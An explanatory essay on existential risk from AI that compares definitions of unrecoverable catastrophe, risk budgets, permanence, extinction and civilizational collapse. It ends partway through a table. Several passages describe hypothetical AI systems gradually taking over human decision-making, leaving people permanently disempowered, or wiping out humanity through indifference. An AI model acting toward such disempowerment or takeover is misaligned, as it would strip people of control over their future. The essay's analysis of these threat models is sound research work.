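# What Makes an AI-Caused Catastrophe Unrecoverable

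## The basic ideas of catastrophe, recovery and a risk budget

Advanced artificial intelligence could contribute to a worldwide disaster if people misuse it, if developers deploy it carelessly or in a race with competitors, or if a capable system pursues objectives that nobody intended. Humanity could recover from some of these disasters but not others. Many writers on existential risk, the field that studies threats to humanity's whole future, think that whether humanity can recover matters more than how many people die at the time.

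Two invented cases show why. In the first, someone uses an AI system to help design a pathogen, and the resulting pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people. Governments fall and trade stops for years. Then the survivors rebuild, and a century later their descendants live in a civilization at least as capable as the old one. In the second case, nobody dies and life stays comfortable. Governments, companies and courts hand decisions to AI systems, because the systems decide faster and usually better, until people decide nothing important. When some of them want the authority back, they have no way to take it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a similar route in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where each act of delegation may be reasonable but together they leave people with formal authority and no effective influence.

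The pandemic does far more immediate harm. The handover may still do more harm to the future, because people living after it can no longer shape civilization as they like, a freedom the descendants of the pandemic's survivors would keep. How much more harm it does depends on what the AI systems do with their control and on whether the transfer really is permanent. Permanence is much harder to establish than a death toll.

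A change is irreversible if nothing can undo it, as with a death. A loss is unrecoverable if people can never regain what mattered about the earlier state, even in another form. The pandemic involves about 800 million irreversible losses, but civilization as a whole recovers.

### Existential and global catastrophe

The definitions in use go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). An endurable disaster may destroy a great deal, but its victims recover or find ways of coping. A terminal one kills them or cripples them so badly that they lose most of their potential to live as they would wish. Existential risks are both global and terminal, so a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom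 classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as global but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that calling them endurable does not make them acceptable, and that the same events could be terminal for a persecuted people.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the definition that most later authors quote. An existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction of ...". The word "premature" matters because every civilization must end eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, and one that had by then realized a good part of its potential would have suffered no catastrophe. The word "desirable" makes the concept partly a value judgement, as Bostrom accepts. He also added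 a time dimension to his earlier grid, so that a risk's scope can extend beyond everyone alive to all or almost all future generations. Existential risks have this widest scope.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He expressly excludes "new dark ages", terrible as they would be, because they would pass. The destruction need not be total, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, which compares rival definitions, quotes him as including a collapse after which "some remote chance of recovery" remains.

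Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers Bostrom's later definition and Ord's to be essentially equivalent. Extinction destroys potential, so Ord does not need to mention it separately, and both Bostrom and Ord use "humanity" loosely enough to cover descendants who are no longer biologically human. Greaves prefers a similar definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She argues that "potential", on its most useful reading, amounts to the same thing.

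"Global catastrophe" is a looser term. Convergence Analysis cites Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who applied it to risks that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, and the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that it has no single crisp definition. An event can count as a global catastrophe whether or not civilization recovers, so the pandemic is one in either case, but it becomes an existential catastrophe only if civilization fails to recover.

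The handover fits less easily, since it may not harm anyone's well-being at the time. Ord allows for such outcomes and compares them to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child suffers no immediate harm, but the long-term result may still be catastrophic. Some existential catastrophes might therefore not look like catastrophes while they happen, although people usually picture them as the worst of the global catastrophes.

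### Four unrecoverable outcomes

Authors classify unrecoverable outcomes differently. Sienicki and Sienicki list three. Ord also lists three, but his third is an "unrecoverable dystopia" rather than disempowerment. A list of four separates the question of who holds power from the question of whether the arrangement can ever change, which a single category of dystopia would combine.

- Extinction: no living human beings remain.
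- Collapse without recovery: humans survive but never regain the capacities of an advanced civilization.
- Permanent disempowerment: humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose for good any real influence over the course of civilization.
- Lock-in: a set of values, or a distribution of power, becomes so stable that it lasts indefinitely.

These outcomes can overlap. A dictator who used AI to make his regime permanent would lock in a distribution of power and disempower nearly everyone else. The handover is a case of disempowerment, and also of lock-in if the systems in charge never change their objectives. Sienicki and Sienicki reasonably count extinction as a loss of human agency too. Adding up the probabilities of each outcome therefore counts some futures twice. The relevant figure is the probability that at least one of the four occurs.

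Ord applies the term lock-in to every existential catastrophe. For him, losing our potential means being "locked into a bad set of futures", which could be futures with no humans, no civilization, or a civilization in some terrible form. In the narrower sense used in the list, a lock-in need not be bad. It becomes an existential catastrophe when the values or powers that last eliminate most of what the future could have been worth.

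### Expected value

To compare outcomes that may or may not happen, most of these authors use expected value. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that kills 800 million people thus amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring AI systems after deployment, define AI risk in this way, as expected harm:

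R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

Here ω ranges over the possible outcomes, L(ω) is the size of the harm in each and p(ω) is its probability.

The calculation gives very different answers depending on whether L includes the future. Bostrom illustrates this with Derek Parfit's thought experiment, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was far larger, because the surviving 1% could repopulate the Earth and continue a history that has barely begun. Bostrom calculates that if the planet stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then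 be worth a hundred million (10⁸) lives in expectation.

The same arithmetic applies to the two opening cases. Let V be the value of the future if neither happens, and suppose that civilization has a 95% chance of recovering from the pandemic and loses nearly all of V if it doesn't recover. In addition to killing people, the pandemic then reduces the expected value of the future by about 5% of V. If the handover is certain to lose half of V, its expected loss is about ten times as large, even though it kills no one.

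These figures assume that lives have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. Bostrom states these assumptions explicitly, but they are contested. Greaves points out that it is much less clear what follows on a "person-affecting" view, which ties the badness of an outcome to the people it is bad for. Someone with that view might rank the pandemic as the worse of the two cases without miscalculating.

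### The risk budget

A risk budget is the maximum total probability of failure, sometimes weighted by severity, that a developer or a society will accept. A possible failure's charge is the part of the budget it uses up.

Other industries have long had similar caps. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites an aviation standard that failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. It also reports that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

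Researchers have begun to propose budgets for everyday AI systems too. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the operator weights each observed failure by severity, adds up the weights per thousand requests, and compares the total with the budget set for that use. A system that exceeds 100% of its budget is in breach. Banerjee and Raju divide a system's expected harm among its datasets, hardware and models and set an acceptable limit for each. An operator can manage budgets like these from experience, by counting failures and fixing the system after they occur. A budget for catastrophes has to rely on estimates made in advance. It would also have to be introduced in a field where emerging safety practices are often out of line with established risk management, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

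A small example, with invented numbers, shows how such a budget would work. A government decides to accept, over the next ten years, a chance of at most 100 in 100,000 that a given developer's systems cause either the pandemic or the handover. Analysts put the pandemic at 60 in 100,000 and the handover at 30. The two charges come to 90, so the developer may proceed, with 10 to spare. (Simple addition assumes that the two cannot both happen. If they can, it slightly overstates the total.)

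A second government caps only the probability of unrecoverable outcomes, at 20 in 100,000. It therefore also needs the recovery probability Q, which is the probability that no unrecoverable outcome follows once a catastrophe has happened. If Q is 0.95 for the pandemic, only 5% of the pandemic's probability counts toward the cap, or 3 in 100,000 instead of 60. The handover is assumed to be permanent, so its full 30 in 100,000 counts. The total is 33, which exceeds the cap, so the developer must stop. Another developer's systems are more likely to help cause a pandemic and less likely to take over decisions.

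| Chances in 100,000 | Pandemic | Handover | Cap of 100 on all disasters | Cap of 20 on unrecoverable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 60 | 30 | 90: may proceed | 3 + 30 = 33: must stop |
| Second developer | 200 | 5 | 205: must stop | 10 + 5 = 15: may proceed |

Each government allows the developer that the other blocks, so neither cap is simply a stricter version of the other. A risk budget that doesn't mention recovery therefore leaves open which developer may go ahead.

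The handover raises a further difficulty. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total probability of an unrecoverable outcome into two parts:

P(unrecoverable) = p(1 − Q) + r

Here p is the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe, and r is the probability of reaching an unrecoverable outcome without one. The pandemic counts toward p and the handover toward r. An official who lists the possible disasters and then asks which of them humanity could recover from will leave out r, so the handover will in effect not count against the risk budget.

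It seems better to keep a separate limit on recoverable disasters than to combine the two caps into one with severity weights. If the weights come from Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, a pandemic that kills 800 million people and is certain to end in recovery weighs about as much as a 1-in-12-million chance of extinction, so the deaths would hardly count against the combined cap. A separate limit also fits Bostrom's own remark that endurable does not mean acceptable.

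Whichever form the budget takes, it depends heavily on Q. If Q for the pandemic were 0.5 instead of 0.95, the second developer's charge for it under the unrecoverable cap would rise from 10 to 100, five times the whole allowance.

### Three accounts of recoverability

How one estimates Q depends on what one thinks makes a catastrophe unrecoverable. On the first account, it is the kind of disaster, since some kinds are unrecoverable by their nature. On the second, whether a civilization can recover depends on what the survivors still know, possess and can organize. On the third, a loss is unrecoverable to the extent that it closes off futures that people might later have had reason to choose.

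These are analytical positions, not named schools, and authors often mix them. In 2002 Bostrom sorted disasters into endurable and terminal, which resembles the first account. By 2013 he was also arguing that it is valuable to keep humanity's options open while it remains unsure of its ultimate aims. Sienicki and Sienicki lean towards the second account when they imagine two catastrophes with comparable losses but very different futures, because one leaves knowledge, coordination and the means of reconstruction in place and the other permanently removes them.

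## What it means to call a loss permanent

The definitions of collapse, disempowerment and lock-in all contain terms such as "never", "for good" or "indefinitely". Until someone defines those terms, nobody can estimate Q, the probability that no unrecoverable outcome follows a catastrophe.

Suppose that a century after the pandemic in the opening example, the survivors still live in small farming towns without electricity or universities. A historian among them writes that the loss of the old civilization is permanent. She could mean any of four things:

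- Nobody can undo the change.
- People can never regain what mattered about the old civilization, even in another form.
- Recovery has not happened by a certain date.
- Recovery is improbable.

A loss is unrecoverable only if people can never regain what mattered. Writers often treat other claims about a loss, which are easier to establish, as proof that it is unrecoverable.

Irreversibility is the easiest to show, since every disaster that kills people is irreversible, even if society later recovers completely. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovery need not recreate present institutions or technologies, as long as people regain enough capacity for a viable future. A rebuilt civilization with different fuels and no nation states could still count as a recovery. The distinction between irreversible and unrecoverable disappears only with extinction, because no one survives to rebuild.

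What counts as regaining "what mattered" depends partly on values. Torres (2015) points out in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that an anarcho-primitivist might think life reaches its full potential only when humanity returns to hunting and gathering. Someone with that view might see the farming towns as progress.

### Long delays and low estimates

A century without recovery shows that recovery is slow, but it could still happen later. Suppose the towns have a 0.1% chance each year of beginning a lasting recovery. There is a 90% chance that they will not have begun one after a century. But if the annual chance stays the same and the population survives, the chance that they still will not have begun one after 10,000 years is less than 1 in 20,000.

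Now suppose the annual chance is zero because the old civilization used up something industry needs. Nine times out of ten, the first century would look the same as before, so the historian can't tell from the delay alone which situation she is in. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend that anyone who measures failure to recover by a given date report only that. To claim permanence, one also has to explain why restoration would remain out of reach.

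"Recovery is improbable" has a similar problem. If the chance of recovery is 0.1% each year, recovery is improbable within a century but almost certain eventually, so the claim means little without a time limit. Even an estimate of the chance of ever recovering expresses uncertainty about which course history will take, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating a low estimate as proof that the loss is already irreversible. Analysts who give the towns a 5% chance of ever recovering may have identified an obstacle that will probably last forever, or they may just know very little about how societies rebuild. If they learned that a library of engineering manuals had survived, they might raise their estimate to 60%, although the towns' real prospects would not have changed.

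### Why permanence depends on probability

Greaves argues that it is useless to call a loss permanent only if recovery is impossible, because almost nothing is strictly impossible. That standard would avoid estimates, but even extinction would not meet it. However unlikely it is, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom.

Ignoring such fanciful possibilities and considering only "live" ones does not avoid the need to estimate probabilities because, as Greaves notes, a possibility is live when its probability is high enough.

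In Greaves's other argument, which doesn't depend on exotic physics, a totalitarian regime takes over the world. Its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. The best future open to humanity is as good as it was before, so anyone who measured humanity's potential by that future would have to conclude that the takeover had not reduced that potential. Greaves thinks the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe. This seems right, since a 1% chance of regaining freedom is worth far less than already having it.

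Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already used a similar regime to criticize Bostrom's definition, which requires the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. If the takeover doesn't satisfy the definition, then the definition omits the kind of event that people concerned about existential risk want to prevent. If the takeover does satisfy it and humanity later escapes, then the destruction wasn't permanent. They concluded that potential comes in degrees, and proposed an earlier version of the expected-value definition that Greaves prefers.

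Greaves adds that the loss must be permanent. Leaving that condition aside for the moment, an event C causes a large enough loss if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α [E(V) − E_X(V)]

Here E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C(V) is what it would be if C happened, and E_X(V) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The bracket is therefore everything humanity has to lose, and α is the fraction of it that counts as a large loss. The expected values use the probabilities that the available evidence supports. The definition considers only what C would cause, so discovering that a secret lock-in had already happened would not be a further catastrophe.

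Greaves doesn't attach values to her dictatorship, but some invented ones show how the definition works. Let an open future be worth 100, extinction 0, and the dictatorship 1 if it lasts. The best remaining future is still worth 100 after the takeover, but the expected value is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99

The takeover has therefore destroyed about 98% of the expected value of the future. If the chance of escape is e, the expected value is 1 + 99e. If a loss must exceed 90% to count as existential, the takeover stops counting once the chance of escape reaches about 9%. With a 50% cutoff, it stops counting at about 49.5%.

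A dictatorship with a 30% chance of falling is thus an existential catastrophe under a 50% cutoff but not under a 90% one. Learning more about the dictatorship wouldn't settle which cutoff is right, because the cutoff is a choice. Greaves accepts this and suggests 90%, but says 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks some vagueness is appropriate because the concept itself is vague.

The result also depends on how bad life under the regime would be. The table adds a regime worse than extinction, with a value of −50, and a comfortable one worth 50.

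| Value of the regime if it lasts | Expected value with a 1% chance of escape | Chance of escape at which it stops counting (90% cutoff) | Chance of escape at which it stops counting (50% cutoff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 9.1% | 49.5% |
| −50 | −48.5 | 40% | 66.7% |
| 50 | 50.5 | Never counts | Never counts |

If the regime is worse than extinction, its takeover counts on the stricter cutoff even when people have a one-in-three chance of ending it. The comfortable regime resembles the handover in the opening example, which was certain to lose half the value of the future. It doesn't count on either cutoff, however secure it is, because it never costs more than 50%. A permanent loss of control may therefore fall short of an existential catastrophe on this definition. (All these figures assume that an escape would come early enough to restore the full 100.)

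### Judging at the time and judging afterwards

Greaves also considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value, whatever its probability of doing so. The dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape would then have a 99% chance of being an existential catastrophe. The people living under it could never be sure that it was one, because it might still fall, however long it had lasted.

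Judging catastrophes by their outcomes also has a strange consequence. Even trivial actions affect which people are born, so helping somebody across the road could unforeseeably lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later. The help would then count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this odd but mostly harmless, since refusing to help could just as easily have led to disaster, and nobody has reason to spend money preventing such help. The definition could require the harm to be reasonably predictable, but she observes that one might as well then define the catastrophe by its expected value.

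Judgements based on probabilities raise a puzzle too. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. By 2023 the evidence already includes the takeover, so taking it into account again doesn't lower the expected value of the future, and it seems not to count as a catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging the takeover by the evidence available just before it happened.

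The choice of definition makes only a limited difference to policy. Reducing the chance of a takeover that would probably last reduces existential risk under either definition. A risk budget has to use probabilities in both cases because it relies on estimates made in advance.

If the dictatorship unexpectedly falls, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call this an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly raises expected value. On the invented values, it rises from 1.99 to 100. Greaves would likewise describe the whole history as an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. The loss would not have been permanent, but people would still have been right at the time to treat preventing the takeover as more important than almost anything else.

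This also reconciles Greaves, who classifies the takeover by its probabilities, with Sienicki and Sienicki, who warn that a low probability of recovery doesn't prove permanence. Greaves's classification describes how bad humanity's prospects have become, so it can be correct even if humanity later recovers. If there were a hundred such dictatorships, she would class every takeover as an existential catastrophe and still expect about one regime to fall.

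The chance of escape might also disappear. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count this as another existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose a large fraction of its remaining expected value. With the invented values, that would fall from 1.99 to 1, a loss of just under half, which would narrowly miss a 50% cutoff. The absolute loss is less than 1 point, compared with about 98 for the takeover. Because each loss is measured as a fraction of what remained, the number of existential catastrophes is a poor guide to how much humanity has lost.

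### Enormous losses that end

The inequality measures the size of a loss but not how long the damage lasts. Greaves illustrates the difference with a case she admits is unrealistic. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims outnumber all the people expected to live from 2200 onwards. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal.

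If a sadist makes enough people suffer, the outcome is as bad as extinction. For example, if the normal future is worth 100 and the suffering subtracts 100, the total is 0, the same as if humanity had gone extinct. But the people alive in 2200 still have the same future ahead of them as if the sadist had never existed.

In one sense this loss is permanent too, since it will always be true that the torture took place. Greaves distinguishes a more useful sense, in which a loss is permanent if, whichever date one chooses, the event has removed a large fraction of the value of the future from that date onwards. The sadist's crime is not permanent in this sense, because it does not remove a large fraction of the value of the future after 2200. The dictatorship is permanent, as judged at the time of the takeover, because it will probably still be in power on any later date. Greaves includes permanence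 in her preferred definition because the cases that worry people in practice reduce the value of the whole future.

Requiring a loss to be permanent is too strict if the word is taken literally. Torres notes that one might object to "permanent" because it excludes a civilization that is severely crippled for millions or even billions of years but then recovers. Bostrom's illustration assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years. A collapse lasting 950 million of those years would destroy about 95% of the value of that future, if life during the collapse were worth very little. Yet it wouldn't count as permanent, because civilization would be fully recovered for the last 50 million years.

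It seems better to treat a loss as permanent if it lasts for nearly all of the time humanity would otherwise have had. If that time were a billion years, a dark age of a thousand years would be far too short to count, since it would take up only a millionth of it.

### Is the category superfluous?

If permanence is a matter of probability and degree, we may not need a separate category of unrecoverable outcomes. Arepo (2022) argues in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* that the category is superfluous. On this view, supposedly permanent collapses and tyrannies are bad mainly because they keep humanity on Earth, where it would go extinct much sooner than if it had spread into space, so we could count them as causes of premature extinction.

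Arepo argues that defining "unrecoverable" by probability doesn't make it a workable category, because almost every setback, even one as small as the 2008 financial crisis, has some effect on the chance of extinction. The present risk of extinction is also so hard to estimate that, on some assumptions, civilization may already be in an "unrecoverable" state.

Arepo proposes to model the probabilities directly. Civilization moves between states, two of which are extinction and a secure interstellar future, and the model gives the probability of passing from each state to every other. (Mathematicians call this a Markov chain.) In a very simple version, the farming towns have a chance r of recovering each year and a chance x of dying out, so the probability that they eventually recover is

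r / (r + x)

If r is 0.1% and x is 0.01%, this is about 91%. If x is instead 1%, it is about 9%. We can compare the two cases without labeling either one recoverable or unrecoverable.

Labels of this kind can also mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a policy that mainly prevents recoverable catastrophes lowers Q, because the remaining ones are worse on average. An official who looked only at Q would think the policy had made things worse, even if the overall risk had fallen.

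The best reply is that the word "unrecoverable" would add nothing to a complete model, with the right probabilities and a value for every state, but that such a model needs those values. Treating every permanent loss as a form of premature extinction leaves them out. For example, humanity might permanently lose control of its future and still settle other stars and survive for as long as physics allows. Arepo concedes that the reduction to extinction fails for a totalitarian government that rules until the heat death of the universe, but objects to calling such a loss "existential", since civilization would still exist. This objection is to the name and does not make the loss any smaller.

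Counting everything as extinction can also put the disaster at the wrong date. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine an inescapable regime that rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. The takeover did most of the damage, thousands of years before the eruption. Arepo's model could represent this correctly only if its builder had already asked whether the regime left any way out.

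In practice nobody has a complete model, and the probabilities that matter most are the hardest to observe. The towns have opposite futures depending on whether their annual chance of recovery is 0.1% or zero, but researchers could barely tell which it was after a century of experience. To find out, they have to look for something that could hold the chance at zero and ask how long it would last. They would have to do this to fill in Arepo's model too, but a separate category makes the step harder to skip. Greaves similarly defends narrower definitions because they help people focus on the cases that matter, though they are somewhat less general.

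## Human extinction and collapse without recovery

Human extinction would leave nobody to rebuild, so humans could not recover by their own efforts. But much of what mattered about humanity might continue without them or come back later, so extinction may not be a clear case of an unrecoverable catastrophe.

Whether an AI-caused catastrophe is unrecoverable depends partly on what "humanity" means. Bostrom and Ord use the word to include descendants who are no longer biologically human, and Ord also includes any new moral agents that people create. AI could therefore end *Homo sapiens* without ending everything the species might have led to, or end those prospects while the species survives.

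### Successors, new species and recreated humans

If AI systems killed everyone and then built a civilization of billions of artificial minds with lives as rich as ours, the deaths of eight billion people would be irreversible. Whether the future would also be lost depends on whether the successors' future could stand in for humanity's. Sienicki and Sienicki class human extinction as existential on the assumption that it would end humanity's prospects. They accept that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects must define what continuity requires and revise the classification.

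Whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on how likely the successors are to build a good civilization. Suppose, for illustration, that the human future is worth 100 and an empty one 0, and that the successors' civilization has probability s of being as good as ours would have been and is otherwise worth nothing. The expected loss from the takeover is then 100(1 − s). On Greaves's definition, the takeover stops counting as an existential catastrophe once s reaches 10% with a 90% cutoff, or 50% with a 50% cutoff. It would still be the largest mass killing in history, and someone with a person-affecting view might not care about s at all.

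There are good reasons to expect s to be low. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system need not be conscious to be dangerous. A system could therefore outlast us and run factories and launch spacecraft for a million years with no one there to benefit. If the systems were conscious, their lives might be miserable. A takeover that kills everyone also gives little reason to think the system has good values. *Extinction of the human species* describes a system that wipes people out by changing the environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to their survival. Such a system might still create something worthwhile, but only by luck. s would be much higher if people instead chose, over generations, to leave the world to minds they had good reason to think conscious and decent, even though *Homo sapiens* would still be extinct.

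If an engineered pandemic killed every human but no other animals, another intelligent species might eventually evolve. Bostrom has raised this possibility, but he says that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future.

The wait for another species capable of building a civilization might matter less than one would expect. About 66 million years have passed since the asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs' reign, and a second wait of that length would take up less than 7% of the time left if Earth stays habitable for another billion years. The bigger problem is that such a species may never evolve. As far as anyone knows, this has happened only once on Earth, so we can't estimate the odds from how often it happens. If the chance is 10%, and the new species would do as well as we would have done, the expected value of the future after human extinction is about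 9% of what it would have been had we survived.

The possibility that a new species will evolve doesn't stop extinction from counting as an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition. She compares the value lost in an event with the value lost in immediate, painless extinction, and a new species might evolve after either. The value at stake falls from 100 to about 91, but extinction still loses all of it. AI successors make more difference because they exist only if extinction happens in a particular way. They also make re-evolution less likely, since a system that had remade the Earth's surface for its own purposes might leave no room for another species.

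Third, machines might recreate humans, perhaps from frozen embryos or genetic records. In *With a Whimper*, the economists Geruso and Spears (2023) mention artificial wombs and synthetic nannies as technologies an optimist might hope for, but they doubt that anyone should be confident of having them within 300 years. If somebody built such a system before a catastrophe and it worked, *Homo sapiens* would be only temporarily extinct. Civilization might then recover, although every death would still be irreversible.

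The new people would have no parents or living traditions, and the machines raising them would decide what they learned about the old world. If the machines kept that authority forever, extinction would have given way to permanent disempowerment, but if they eventually handed it over, the new humans could regain most of what mattered. The absence of humans at a given date therefore doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. In practice this exception is tiny, because nobody has built a system that could do this, and a risk assessment should not assume one will exist until somebody has.

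### Survivors who cannot replace themselves

Humanity's fate may also be nearly settled while people are still alive. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a pandemic could be a primary cause of extinction only if it reached nearly everyone and was either extremely lethal or caused infertility at extremely high rates. If a virus sterilized everyone but killed nobody, eight billion people would go on living, with hospitals and laboratories intact, and researchers would have several decades to find a remedy. Forty elderly people on an island, the only survivors of a war, would have far less chance of preventing extinction.

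As things stand, neither the eight billion people nor the islanders can have children. Biology and technology might well allow the eight billion to survive, but almost nothing could save the islanders. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish the loss of reproductive viability from completed extinction, and say that any argument from one to the other needs explicit assumptions about biology and technology.

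The islanders' case also shows that the date of the last death can be a misleading guide to when humanity lost its future. Humanity lost nearly all of it when the last group capable of having children died. The last islander's death, perhaps thirty years later, is another personal tragedy but hardly changes humanity's prospects.

The number of survivors needed to avoid extinction or permanent collapse depends on their ages, how closely related they are and whether they can reach one another. Five hundred people in one valley may have a better chance than ten thousand scattered along distant coasts in groups of twenty.

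### What counts as a collapse

Most catastrophes would leave many more survivors than that. Judging whether their descendants could regain an advanced civilization requires knowing what the survivors lost.

Sienicki and Sienicki define collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organizational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain global civilization. They ask assessors to name the functions they care about, measure the loss of each and specify what would count as restoring it, but they set no numerical threshold for collapse. An assessor might ask whether farmers still produce enough food for most people to do other work, whether anyone can make steel, electricity and antibiotics, and whether schools can train people to extend scientific knowledge.

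Population is not a function in this sense. Losing half of today's population would be a catastrophe but not in itself a collapse, since the world had only about four billion people in the mid-1970s and already had nuclear power and spaceflight. A world of ten billion people would have collapsed if they were all subsistence farmers.

To regain the lost functions, survivors would need several things at once.

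**People.** There must be enough of them to have children and also to specialize. A village in which everyone farms cannot train a metallurgist.

A pandemic leaves survivors with fields, seeds, livestock and stored grain, but a nuclear war might leave them with much less food because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years. *Extinction of the human species* cites one estimate that more than five billion people could die in a war between the United States and Russia, but also cites a rival model with less smoke and milder effects.

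**Knowledge.** Printed books can last for centuries, but digital records need working hardware and electricity. Other knowledge isn't recorded at all, such as the skills an engineer picks up over years of casting turbine blades.

**Energy and minerals.** Industry needs heat, motive power and metals, and the old civilization will have used up some of the easiest sources.

**Cooperation.** Specialists have to trust other people to feed them. Regions with iron and regions with fuel have to trade without being robbed.

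Because all five requirements must be met, a high estimate of the chance of recovery is harder to justify than it looks. If each requirement had an independent 99% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be about 95%. With 90% for each, it would be only 59%. But the requirements are not independent. Towns that cooperate will preserve more knowledge and grow more food, so the chance of meeting all five is probably higher than the product of the individual chances.

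### Estimates of recovery

The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote *What We Owe the Future*, is among those optimistic about recovery. Even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people, leaving about 8 million, he would put the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95%.

The number is less surprising given who the 8 million would include. If deaths fell evenly, an occupation with ten million members would still have ten thousand survivors. Common skills such as small-scale farming and basic repair would survive almost everywhere. Ord adds in *The Precipice* that isolated peoples have founded civilizations independently several times, and that survivors of a collapse would have advantages those founders lacked, including domesticated crops and animals, ruins full of useful materials, and evidence that an advanced civilization is possible.

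In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022), the researcher Luisa Rodriguez also considered natural resources, knowledge, institutions, cultural norms and the example of earlier civilizations. She concluded that survivors could industrialize again, but potentially much more slowly, because they would have less access to resources and would have to relearn crucial skills. The post is now labeled "outdated research". In her earlier post, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020), she considered only whether collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, leaving aside stagnation and permanent dystopia. MacAskill's figure covers more than either post, since people would have to survive, industrialize again and regain present technology.

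All of these are judgements rather than measurements. The introduction to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview published by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, says that very few people have spent serious time on the question. More work would help, but it couldn't supply the missing data, because no worldwide industrial civilization has ever collapsed.

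The nearest historical cases suggest different conclusions about recovery. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, describe the Black Death as the largest proportional population shock in European history, and cite evidence that ordinary people's living standards rose afterwards. But the plague left most of Europe's tools and institutions in place, and medieval Europe had no industry as complex as semiconductor manufacturing to rebuild. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Those societies had to rebuild during a conquest, so their history is weak evidence of how they would have fared if left alone.

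The optimists' best argument is that survivors could have a very long time to recover. The same review cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural hazards have less than a 1-in-870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. For almost all of that time, people and their ancestors lived in small groups without industry, so the estimate may apply better to survivors of a collapse than to us. If the survivors' annual chance of beginning a lasting recovery is only 1 in 100,000, and natural hazards are their only threat, the simple version of Arepo's model gives them about a 90% chance of eventually recovering.

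This reasoning fails if new hazards, such as dangerous pathogens left in circulation by the catastrophe, shorten the time available for recovery. It also fails if something keeps the annual chance of recovery at or very near zero. The two most discussed possible causes are a population that doesn't grow back and a shortage of natural resources.

### Would the population grow back?

Parfit assumed that the 1% who survived a hypothetical nuclear war could repopulate the Earth. Geruso and Spears question assumptions of this kind in a chapter of the anthology *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), as do Alexandrie and Eden in another chapter.

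Geruso and Spears study how the population could shrink without a catastrophe if people choose to have small families. Where few children die, women must have about 2.05 children on average to replace their generation. The rate in the United States in 2020 was 1.66, which makes each generation about a fifth smaller than the last. If the whole world settled at that rate, annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million in about 2345, and to 10 million a century after that.

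Geruso and Spears argue that no known force pushes birth rates back to two per woman, though many people expect them to recover before then. They found 27 countries with reliable records where average lifetime births had fallen below 1.9 among women born since 1950. The average had not risen above two again in any of them. They also doubt that high-fertility religious groups will reverse the decline, because birth rates are falling in those groups too and many of the children leave.

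If catastrophe survivors behaved in the same way and their numbers halved every century, a population of eight million would fall to one million after three centuries and to fewer than 10,000 after ten.

Alexandrie and Eden examine how a sudden loss of population would affect births. If half of all people died and everything else stayed intact, each surviving worker would have twice as much land and machinery, so wages would rise. The effect on family size depends on which of three models is right.

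| Model | How people decide how many children to have | Long-run population after half of all people die |
|---|---|---|
| Social determinants | They follow norms about family size, whatever their income | Half of what it would have been, unless the norms change |
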